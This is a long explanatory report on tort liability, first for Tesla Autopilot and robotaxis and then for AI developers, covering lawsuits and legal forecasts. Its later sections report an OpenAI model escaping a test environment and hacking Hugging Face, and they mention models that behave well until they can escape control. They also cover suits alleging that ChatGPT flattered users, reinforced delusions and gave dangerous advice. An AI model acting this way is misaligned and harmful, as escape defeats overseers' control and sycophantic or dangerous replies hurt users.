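The verdict came more than six years after the crash. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money, paying $242.6 million after that delay is equivalent to paying about $150 million on the day of the crash. Tesla would have to lose a verdict this large in nearly nine out of ten comparable crashes for its expected liability to match the victims' $129 million loss. If the appeals court cuts the total to $170.3 million, the equivalent payment falls to $105 million, so Tesla would pay less than the victims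 lost even if it lost every case.

This calculation relies on the jury's figure for the harm, which is unusually high. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million. By April 2024, NHTSA had linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot. At the government's value, 13 deaths amount to about $178 million in harm, and the Key Largo award would cover most of that, even after allowing for the delay. This comparison leaves out Tesla's secret settlements, which add to what it paid, and the harm to people who survived.

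Whether expected liability is adequate therefore depends on the value placed on a life and on whether the punitive damages survive. Without them, the award would be worth about $26 million at the time of the crash, or 15% of the $178 million.

The calculation also uses hindsight. In the years before 2019, when Tesla chose how to monitor drivers, no jury had found against it over Autopilot, so it had to guess its chance of losing. Its refusal to settle in 2025 suggests it was still optimistic. A large verdict can change what a company expects in future, but not how it designed a car a decade earlier.

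### What lawsuits have done in other industries

Researchers have looked for the effect of liability on safety in fields with far more cases, and their findings are mixed.

Many states made it harder to sue over car accidents in the 1970s by adopting no-fault insurance, which provided an early test of whether the threat of lawsuits makes driving safer. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that these laws increased traffic deaths, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit had made drivers more careful. A 2001 RAND study had found no such effect. States that adopt no-fault laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect crashes, which could explain some of the disagreement.

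Researchers have studied the effect of lawsuits on safety more extensively in medicine. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020, and most of them found no significant link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, by contrast, found that hospital patient safety gradually worsened in five states that capped damages. Doctors carry insurance, and its price often depends little on their own record. Tesla pays its own claims, so a lawsuit should affect it more directly.

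Small aircraft are the closest parallel to driver assistance, since in both cases the manufacturer and the user influence safety. A 1994 law barred most suits against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that planes had fewer accidents once these suits were barred, and that pilots and owners behaved more carefully, apparently because they could no longer count on compensation. Limiting suits might also make drivers using Autopilot more careful, but it cannot have that effect on a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, who has no control over the software.

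Evidence about delay is also mixed. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that companies facing more liability spent more on research into new products, except at very high levels of liability, where they spent less. Marchant and Bazzi cite childhood vaccines as a product that high liability deterred. In the 1980s, before Congress set up a compensation fund, several manufacturers stopped making them and prices rose sharply. Vaccine makers sold millions of doses at low prices and faced claims worth far more than the price of a dose. Robotaxi companies have paid nothing comparable so far, so they look more like the companies that moderate liability pushed to invest.

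### Separating the causes

Regulators who could stop a company's cars had the fastest effect. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, and California suspended Cruise 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Lawsuits did more for the victims, since suspending a permit doesn't compensate them. Costs and weak demand best explain why carmakers gave up on level 3. Concern for reputation encouraged Waymo to publish its safety data, but it also led Cruise to focus on news coverage when it should have been telling regulators about the dragging.

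These pressures are hard to separate because each one affects the others. Regulators' crash records help lawyers, and lawsuits can uncover evidence that regulators have not seen, such as the crash data in the Key Largo case. California will not let a company operate unless it can pay damages, so the permit depends partly on tort law. An injury that leads to a claim can also frighten customers and investors.

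Comparing the three companies does not isolate the effect of liability either. They faced much the same law but different expected liability, because Tesla could share the blame with its customers, while Cruise and Waymo had no driver to share it with. Alphabet could also afford to spend years on testing before Waymo earned much money.

A better comparison is between Tesla's robotaxis and its Autopilot. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it kept the cars within a small mapped area and put an employee in each one to monitor it. It had never confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Texas did not yet require a permit for driverless cars, so state approval does not explain the difference. Tesla would have been the obvious defendant in any robotaxi crash, so its caution fits the idea that liability makes a company careful when nobody else can take the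 blame. But a crash would also have been embarrassing in the first weeks of a heavily publicised service, and the software may not have been good enough to run without a monitor.

A state that changed its liability rules but not its safety rules would provide a much clearer test. Florida would have come close if it had passed the 2026 bill limiting claims against makers of driver-assistance systems. Researchers could then have compared crashes there with crashes in neighbouring states. But Tesla sends much the same software to cars in every state, so a weaker incentive to make it safe in Florida might have affected drivers in other states too.

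## How well do the early forecasts score, and why did some fail?

Of the eight early claims, one has held, four have partly held, two have failed and one is not yet due.

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A: liability will move from drivers to manufacturers | Partly held | Robotaxi companies pay for crashes, but a supervising driver bore 67% of the fault at Key Largo |
| B: existing tort law will cope without broad new statutes | Held | No state has replaced negligence and products liability for these cars |
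| C: products liability will give makers very strong safety incentives | Partly held | Regulators acted before most of Tesla's corrections to Autopilot |
| D: fear of liability will delay or stop the technology | Partly held | Audi dropped its level 3 system, but Mercedes sold one under the same law |
| E: makers will accept liability themselves | Partly held | Waymo pays for its own fleet; Volvo sold no car that its pledge covered |
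| F: personal auto insurance will shrink sharply | Not yet due | KPMG's date is 2040, though premiums have risen 85% since 2015 |
| G: federal rules will arrive soon, including compulsory car-to-car radio | Failed | NHTSA withdrew the radio proposal in 2023 |
| H: fully self-driving cars will be sold around 2020 and be common by 2025 | Failed | No carmaker sold one by 2025 |

The claims rated "partly held" vary widely. Claim A, on liability moving to manufacturers, came close to fully holding, because it was made most confidently about cars with no driver, and the companies running those cars do pay. Claim C, on safety incentives, came close to failing, because Villasenor called the incentives "very strong" and the evidence supports a weaker claim.

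Claim D is harder to score. Liability probably pushed some carmakers towards driver assistance, but it did not keep Waymo off the road. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that people who wanted Congress to preempt state tort law had exaggerated the coming wave of injury suits. No such wave has arrived, but a few thousand robotaxis were unlikely to cause one.

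Claim B, that existing tort law will cope, has held up so far, but only while automated cars are rare. Robert Rabin, a Stanford law professor, told the Daily Journal, in *EV litigation regulation will continue changing*, that he does not expect tort law to manage once fully automated cars dominate the roads. He would replace tort lawsuits over these cars with something like workers' compensation. With only one robotaxi for every 70,000 vehicles, it is too early to tell whether he is right.

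### Turning words into scores

Verdicts like these treat a hesitant forecast and a confident one alike. Forecasting researchers ask for a probability instead, and many then use a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

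Claim H was that fully self-driving cars would be sold around 2020 and be common by 2025. This did not happen, so a forecaster who was 90% confident scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, one who was 60% confident scores 0.36, and one who guessed 50% scores 0.25. If the cars had arrived on time, they would have scored 0.01, 0.16 and 0.25. Saying 90% instead of 60% would have improved the score by 0.15 if the cars came and worsened it by 0.45 if they didn't, so it made sense only for someone who thought their arrival more than 75% likely.

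Most of the early authors gave no probabilities, so the scorer has to infer them. A strict scorer might treat every claim as a firm prediction at 90% and count "partly held" as a miss. A generous one might count "partly held" as a success and base the probability on the wording: 90% for a firm statement, 70% for a mixture of "likely" and "may", 60% for a plan or company target, and 50% for a bare "may". Claim F, on personal auto insurance, is not scored because it is not yet due.

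| Claim | Strict reading | Score | Generous reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: liability moves to manufacturers | 90%, no | 0.81 | 70%, yes | 0.09 |
| B: tort law copes | 90%, yes | 0.01 | 90%, yes | 0.01 |
| C: very strong safety incentives | 90%, no | 0.81 | 90%, yes | 0.01 |
| D: liability delays or stops the cars | 90%, no | 0.81 | 50%, yes | 0.25 |
| E: makers accept liability | 90%, no | 0.81 | 90%, yes | 0.01 |
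| G: federal rules and radios | 90%, no | 0.81 | 60%, no | 0.36 |
| H: cars sold by 2020, common by 2025 | 90%, no | 0.81 | 60%, no | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.70 | | 0.16 |

The forecasters did nearly three times worse than a coin flip on the strict reading and clearly better than one on the generous reading. The biggest factor is how the four "partly held" claims are counted. If the strict scorer still assigned 90% to every forecast but counted those four as successes, the average would fall to 0.24. Softening the percentages while still counting the four claims as misses would lower it only to 0.44.

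Claim D scores 0.25 on the generous reading whatever happens. A forecast that liability "may" delay a technology cannot be badly wrong, but it gives a carmaker or legislator very little information. Seven claims are also too few to measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true. Checking whether someone's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time would take dozens of them.

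### Forecasters who did give numbers

Question platforms avoid the wording problem because they collect probabilities before anyone knows the answer. *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, drew 198 forecasters, who put the chance at 35%. The answer was no, so their score was 0.12. A carmaker's executive who was 90% sure it would happen would have scored 0.81.

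The Wharton School and the company Good Judgment ran a longer test, a forecasting tournament, between July 2017 and August 2018. It had nearly 1,600 forecasters and 17 questions, eight of them about self-driving vehicles (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018, *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*). The forecasters were initially optimistic on six of those eight. They gave General Motors about a 70% chance of testing a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018, but GM did not.

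The crowd predicted Congress's actions more accurately. One question asked whether the president would sign a law by the end of 2017 letting companies deploy more cars that did not meet federal standards. Forecasters began at about 70% for "no" and became more confident as the deadline approached. They thought Congress had too much else to do.

The forecasters did worst on whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018. Their estimate began at about 75% and fell to 15%, partly because of worries about legal liability. The organisers resolved the question as "yes", so the early estimate scores 0.06 and the late one 0.72, where lower is better. The doubt was somewhat understandable, since the organisers counted a service for selected riders and allowed an employee in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat.

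The crowd's estimate moved to the right answer before the deadline on 15 of the 17 questions, sometimes only weeks ahead. People who forecast in a law review or a white paper can't revise their forecasts this way. Practice and talent probably helped too, since three of the ten most accurate forecasters had also reached the top ten in a similar tournament in 2016.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded several robot companies, made dated forecasts on January 1, 2018, and has published a review of them every year since 2019. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also checks twenty dated predictions by industry executives. He found that none of the eighteen that had fallen due had come true. Brooks is a sceptic who chose the list himself, so it probably overstates how wrong the industry was on average, but selection alone would hardly explain eighteen misses out of eighteen.

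He made the opposite error himself. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo was offering something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years early. He doesn't fully concede the point, because Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck and sometimes choose their own stopping places. That objection matters a good deal for claim H, which concerns what the technology can do, but much less for claim A, since Waymo is responsible for its remote staff as well as its software.

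Brooks also wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was not on a path to a real robotaxi service. By October, Tesla's cars had covered more than three million miles without a supervisor, so his judgment already looks too harsh.

### Right direction, wrong date

The early forecasts usually got the direction right. Cars did start to drive themselves, companies did start to pay for crashes, and repairs did become more expensive. Forecasters were worse at predicting dates, and this continued after the early disappointments. In 2023, McKinsey found that industry experts had pushed their expected dates back by two to three years since 2021, and its 2025 survey found a further delay of one to two years. In 2023, the experts expected private cars that could drive themselves in cities to arrive in 2030, at first on a pilot scale. In 2025 they expected them in 2032, so the predicted wait was still seven years.

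Estimates of when self-driving cars will take over the new-car market differ by decades. KPMG expected every new vehicle from 2025 on to be able to drive itself. Another Metaculus question, *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US be fully autonomous?* (Anthony, 2017), closed in January 2020 with an estimate of late 2031. *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) predicts that half of new cars will be autonomous no earlier than 2045.

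Todd Litman, a transport planner, thinks the optimists drew on the wrong precedents, digital cameras and smartphones, which replaced older products within a few years. A car costs far more, lasts far longer and faces much more regulation, and a software failure that would be a nuisance on a phone can kill somebody on a road. RAND's figure of about thirty years for a new safety feature to spread through the fleet was a better precedent, and it was available in 2014.

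Forecasts of legal dates have done better than forecasts of a mass market. KPMG projected the first lawsuits for 2017 to 2020, cases and appeals for 2020 to 2025, and settled tort law by 2040. Oscar Nilsson sued GM in January 2018 and the Key Largo jury reached its verdict in August 2025, both within those periods. A first lawsuit needs only one crash and one willing claimant, so it can happen before there is a finished product with millions of buyers.

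### Legal forecasts that depended on the cars

Lawyers who predict how courts will treat self-driving cars have to make assumptions about the cars, and many did not state theirs. As late as 2020, Marchant and Bazzi wrote that driverless vehicles were "soon expected to be commercialized and widely available", and based their assessment of juries on that expectation.

In *Commuting to Mars*, Ryan Calo (2019), a law professor at the University of Washington, criticised Abraham and Rabin's plan for a national compensation fund that manufacturers would pay into. "The authors' proposal is certain; the future is not," he wrote. The fund would begin once highly automated vehicles made up about a quarter of those on the road. The plan assumed that households would go on owning and insuring their cars, but Calo expected companies or cities to own fleets, which would change who owed what to whom.

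Calo also had a precedent. In the 1990s the US Department of Transportation assumed that the intelligence would be in the road, with cars following virtual rails, and it paid for a widely publicised demonstration in California in 1997. If that approach had been adopted, injured people might now be suing highway authorities, and most of the argument about carmakers' software would have been irrelevant.

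Calo was right about the fleets, at least so far. His criticism also affects how some of the claims should be scored. Volvo's promise under claim E, that makers will accept liability, applied only if Volvo sold a self-driving car, which it has not done. It is fairer to call that part of the claim untested than false, but a crash victim in 2015 who expected the promise to apply soon would have learned nothing useful from it.

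One early work, a legal digest from the National Academies Press that Kyle Graham co-wrote in about 2016, did state its assumptions. The authors wrote that any forecast about liability had to be probabilistic and explicit about its assumptions. They assumed that companies would mass-market the cars to consumers, and they listed city taxi fleets among the possible developments that could upset their forecast.

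### Lawyers looked past the supervised car

The digest also predicted the order of lawsuits unusually well. It expected injured people to sue mostly the users of the cars at first, and manufacturers later. It expected early disputes to involve drivers who switched on a system where it was not meant to work. The injured person might then accuse the manufacturer of giving inadequate warnings and failing to build in an automatic safeguard. This closely matches the Key Largo case, which arose from a crash three years after the digest. The digest was less accurate in predicting that early suits would target sensors and other hardware more than software, since Autopilot's missing geofence was a software problem.

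Most of the legal debate was about fully driverless cars, which raise the more interesting question of who is liable when nobody is at the wheel. But supervised systems went on sale first and in far larger numbers, and they have produced most of the known lawsuits and every known jury verdict. Lawyers who studied earlier machines were better prepared for these cases. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) reviewed the history of aircraft autopilots and cruise control. They found that people kept holding the human responsible even as the machine did more of the work, and they thought a legal crisis over driverless cars was unlikely.

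The order of the cases may also distort the assessment of claim A. Graham warned in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (2012) that the first lawsuits over a new technology may differ from later ones, and that the rules judges make in them can last surprisingly long. If the appeals court rules on Autopilot in the Key Largo case, lawyers will probably cite its reasoning in robotaxi cases too, even though a robotaxi passenger can't press the accelerator.

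### Forecasters with something to sell

Litman writes that most of the optimistic predictions come from people with a financial interest in the industry. Carmakers made many such predictions. According to PropertyCasualty360's *The latest on autonomous vehicles* (2025), in 2016 Volvo was aiming for 2020, Nissan promised ten autonomous models within four years, and Tesla suggested that within two years an owner could summon a car from across the country. Rinehart recalls in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (2024) that Elon Musk said in 2013 that Tesla would be making self-driving cars by 2016. In 2019 Musk said a car without a steering wheel or pedals was "probably two years" away.

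An executive's date is partly a sales pitch and partly a target for the engineers. It can attract investors and staff even if the company misses it, and missing it does the company little harm. This becomes a problem when others use the date as evidence. KPMG supported its view that change would come fast by citing the chief executive of Ford, who expected fully autonomous cars on the market within five years. KPMG was offering to help insurers prepare for that change. An insurer reading the white paper might have thought it had two independent opinions, but both came from companies that would benefit from being believed.

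Self-interest doesn't fully explain why some forecasts failed. The Wharton crowd wasn't selling cars, yet its initial forecasts were too optimistic on most questions. Villasenor and RAND had no obvious stake either, and their caution about federal safety standards proved right. A commercial interest can also make people careful, as with the insurance executives who correctly expected little change by 2025.

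### Hindsight and famous forecasts

Claim H looks foolish now, but the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 why such impressions are unreliable. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

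A poor score on Claim G, which covers federal rules and compulsory car-to-car radio, may not mean that the forecaster judged the odds badly. The radio mandate had a formal proposal and a timetable in early 2017, and the change of administration contributed a good deal to its failure. Someone who gave the mandate a 60% chance before the 2016 election would score 0.36 for it, even if 60% was a reasonable estimate at the time. By contrast, the belief that every new car would drive itself by 2025 contradicted evidence already available in 2015.

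Choosing famous forecasts causes a second distortion, because they tend to be bold, and bold forecasts fail more often. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported the results of following 284 experts on politics and economics for about two decades. The average expert did little better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change, and the experts most in demand with journalists tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. The eight claims come from well-known publications, so they probably make early thinking about self-driving cars look worse than it was.

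Selection can also make forecasts look more accurate than they were. A scorer who already knows about Key Largo will notice the paragraph in a long legal digest that anticipated it and pass over the paragraphs about things that never happened. Brooks guards against both problems by leaving the wording of his 2018 predictions unchanged and reviewing them every January, which he plans to do until 2050. Nobody did that for the legal forecasts, and the second half of claim H, that the cars would be common by 2025, has no named author to ask how sure he was.

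## What is now predicted about tort law and AI developers?

Legal forecasts about AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, are recent enough that someone could start a running record of them. The forecasters rarely give probabilities, but most make clear how sure they are, and two of the most prominent have changed their views since 2024.

### Existing law as a sufficient check

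Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the most confident case for leaving the law alone. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that legislators frightened by new machines write rules that age badly. When elevators were new, many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating one that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, a slow walking pace. The general duty to take reasonable care did not need updating, and Dickinson expects it to work for AI too. ChatGPT once generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Under ordinary defamation law, a developer can be liable for such a falsehood if it designed the system badly or kept publishing the statement after learning about it.

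Lior (2024), in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, also trusts existing tort rules to be flexible enough. City Journal's *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026) calls the traditional tort system "well equipped". These arguments are the same kind as Villasenor's 2014 argument about cars, and they are mostly about whether judges will find a rule that fits. Even with a suitable rule, judges could make developers pay for only a small part of the harm.

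Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, used to be more optimistic about the incentives tort law creates. In May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law already applied to the leading developers and could push them towards safer practices. That September, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

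Ramakrishnan now says dangerous AI capabilities are emerging. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI's June 2026 report that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. He still thinks negligence is the best foundation for AI liability, but he calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt.

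### Stronger liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers put other people at risk without bearing the cost. In a post earlier that year, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he was highly confident that existing law falls short and called his own remedies "much more controversial". His forecast therefore depends on changes that courts or legislatures have not yet made.

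He proposes three of them, and he was still defending them in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February.

- Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. Courts already treat some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, this way.
- Developers would have to carry more liability insurance as their models gained more dangerous capabilities.
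- Juries could award punitive damages after a small accident that revealed a risk of a much larger one.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it ignores benefits to other people. Suppose a security tool earns its developer $10 million, saves other companies $100 million and causes $20 million of harm when criminals misuse it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release the tool, even though society would be better off with it. Under negligence, a court could decide that releasing it was reasonable. The objection is weaker for products whose developers can charge for most of the benefit.

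### Fears about the cost

Dean Ball, who drafted much of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, worried that lawsuits would burden AI developers too heavily. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in 2025, he argued that software companies had flourished partly because customers could rarely sue them, since sellers disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and lawyers have struggled to define careful programming. Ball thought AI might end this protection, with severe effects on innovation. He suggested shielding developers that met agreed safety standards, or replacing most lawsuits between developers and customers with contracts that AI systems would negotiate.

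He is more favorable to tort law in a later essay for Big Think. He argues that because nobody knows how large the risks are, it is better to let courts respond to actual injuries than to write guesses into statutes. He concludes that common law "seems well-suited" to handling these risks in the near to medium term, though he still expects cases to take years and states to reach conflicting results.

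Ball has thus moved towards tort law while Ramakrishnan has moved away from relying on it, and they now agree on more than their labels suggest. Both think lawsuits are useful for ordinary injuries, but neither trusts them to prevent a catastrophe.

RAND's 2024 primer on tort liability for large-scale AI damage is a more neutral survey. It concluded that careless developers faced substantial legal risk, that they could reduce that risk by adopting leading safety practices, and that it was unclear how courts would treat harm caused by people who misuse a model. Ramakrishnan was one of its three authors, so its agreement with parts of his other work is not independent confirmation.

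| Author | Forecast | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dickinson | Existing law can handle AI with little change | High; concedes that fault may sometimes be impossible to find |
| Ramakrishnan | Negligence can handle much of the harm, but liability alone is inadequate | High about the need for regulation |
| Weil | Liability can be the main check if lawmakers or courts strengthen it | High about the gaps, lower about the remedies |
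| Dean Ball, in Big Think | Common law suits the near to medium term | Moderate; long-term prospects "far from certain" |
| RAND's primer | Developers face substantial but uncertain exposure | High about the uncertainty |

### Five premises

The optimistic conclusion is that tort law will give AI developers adequate reasons to be careful. It needs five premises.

1. Injured people can trace the harm to a developer.
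2. Courts will find that the developer was at fault or that its product was defective.
3. Injured people will collect their damages.
4. The damages will be close to the size of the harm.
5. Developers will anticipate all this and change their conduct before anyone gets hurt.

Small shortfalls at each stage of a claim add up. If claimants can trace 80% of the harm, win compensation for 60% of that and collect 90% of what they win, developers pay for only 43% of the harm. The average award would have to be 2.3 times the loss to make up the difference.

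### Tracing the harm

Harms from chatbots are among the easiest AI harms to trace, because the conversations leave a written record. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after reading his conversations with ChatGPT. Users and families filed seven more suits against the company on one day that November. In a December 2025 case, the claimant alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her.

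OpenAI faced dozens of private suits by October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That month Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another new case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

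A transcript proves what the chatbot wrote but not what the user would have done without the chatbot. Causation is even harder to prove when the user hurts someone else. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

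Tracing may fail completely if a criminal runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer, since the developer then has no record of the conversation. The handful of companies that make the most capable models can log how people use them, but this helps less as downloadable models catch up.

### Finding fault or a defect

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss it. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 Google and the app's developer, Character.AI, agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the design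 was defective.

Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. If it is, claimants can sue under products liability, but that usually covers only things a company sells or distributes. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not sold that model to anyone, so a claimant would probably have to rely on negligence.

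Even when the law clearly applies, the claimant may be unable to say what went wrong. Dickinson gives the example of a self-driving truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its neural network has mistaken stopped cars for background scenery. No programmer wrote the faulty rule, so there may be no obvious mistake to show a jury. Dickinson thinks courts could extend strict liability or leave such victims uncompensated. Leaving them uncompensated is consistent with his view that tort law works, but it would remove the incentive to prevent these accidents.

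Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower fix. If a model behaves in a way that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a person, such as encouraging a user's suicide, the jury could infer from that behaviour that the developer was careless. Claimants would then not need an expert witness, whom he thinks they may struggle to find because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still hold shares in them, or need their permission to test models. Courts already allow similar inferences when an ordinary product malfunctions, so this would be a modest change, though no court has yet made it for AI.

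The lawyer Elizabeth Och writes that claimants mostly choose negligence because they can use it in virtually any court and on many kinds of facts. She expects state courts to reach inconsistent results. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey would match the rule to the harm, with negligence for some uses of AI and products liability, strict liability or new statutes for others.

The European Union has settled several of these questions by legislation. Its new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The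 directive does not apply to free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially.

These rules should make it easier for Europeans to trace harm and prove a defect. They do much less to change the size of awards, since the directive covers deaths, injuries, damaged property and lost personal data but not purely financial losses. In 2025, the European Commission also abandoned a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless uses of AI.

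### Collecting the money

R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that arbitration clauses keep many consumer disputes out of court and that class actions have become very hard to bring. A developer may therefore pay almost nothing for small losses spread over millions of users.

For larger claims, much depends on insurance. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including W.R. Berkley and Great American, had asked state regulators to let them exclude AI risks. These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice and the clinic's policy excludes AI, the patient may have to collect from the clinic's own funds or sue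 the developer.

AI developers also have trouble getting insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, which is 60 times OpenAI's reported cover.

The exclusions show that insurers cannot yet price the risk. Injured people may still be paid, because the largest developers have raised enough money to pay most claims themselves. Weil's insurance requirement would fill the gap in coverage only if someone were willing to sell the policies. Ball suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may eventually cover catastrophic risks.

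### Matching the size of the harm

Negligence law in most states gives little protection against purely financial or emotional losses. Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and another whose chatbot has sexual conversations with a child and causes her severe distress. He thinks the customer and the child would probably recover nothing under existing negligence law. He wants courts to recognise a duty not to release AI agents that do things the law forbids people to do.

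Catastrophes are harder for tort law to deal with, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer that could pay at most $100 billion takes a one-in-10,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, but its expected liability is at most $10 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

Weil wants to recover the difference through punitive damages for near misses. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he explains that a small harm may show that a system is dangerous before it can cause a huge one. If the developer in the example had a one-in-100 chance of a near miss, a jury would have to add about $99 billion to the ordinary damages. If near misses were ten times as common, $9.9 billion would be enough.

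Awards of that size would be hard to defend on appeal. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, which would limit the punishment for a $1 million accident to about $9 million. It has also allowed courts to consider the harm that could have happened, which supports Weil's argument. But jurors would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never occurred, and experts disagree greatly about that probability.

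Weil himself acknowledges another limit in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He says liability is unlikely to deter a disaster that probably won't be preceded by smaller accidents, such as one caused by a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that liability was useful but did not resolve his largest concerns (openparliament.ca).

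The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. Ordinary damages would cover the cost of investigating and repairing the systems, which is tiny compared with the harm a model could do after escaping its developer's control. Hugging Face would have to sue to recover even that cost.

### Changing conduct in advance

Companies have changed their chatbots after deaths and lawsuits. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued. Character.AI said in October 2025, five months after the *Garcia* ruling, that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Federal regulators and senators were also questioning the companies that autumn, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. These changes may protect later users, but because they followed deaths, they don't support the premise that developers act before anyone gets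 hurt.

A better example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. Ramakrishnan thinks liability may be one reason the industry takes such risks seriously. Anthropic also had its reputation to protect, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the risk of a lawsuit influenced the decision.

Liability can also make companies less careful. A developer that investigates a danger creates documents that a claimant's lawyer can later show to a jury, so it may choose not to investigate. Ramakrishnan considers this problem especially serious for AI, because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors in some catastrophic cases. He doubts these measures would be enough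 without regulation.

A company close to bankruptcy has a different reason to take risks. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a $60 billion judgment, which would leave its shareholders with nothing. It could rush out a new model with a 10% chance of earning $20 billion and a 90% chance of doing $5 billion of harm. On average the gamble would cost society $2.5 billion, but the shareholders would keep $10 billion if it succeeded and lose nothing more if it failed.

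Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, would combine lawsuits with checks before release. She argues in Lawfare that AI should be treated more like medicines. American regulators review medicines before they are sold, and injured patients can often still sue the manufacturers.

### The state suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and misled people about its safety, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. OpenAI has pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Florida had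 already sued OpenAI in June, and British Columbia in September.

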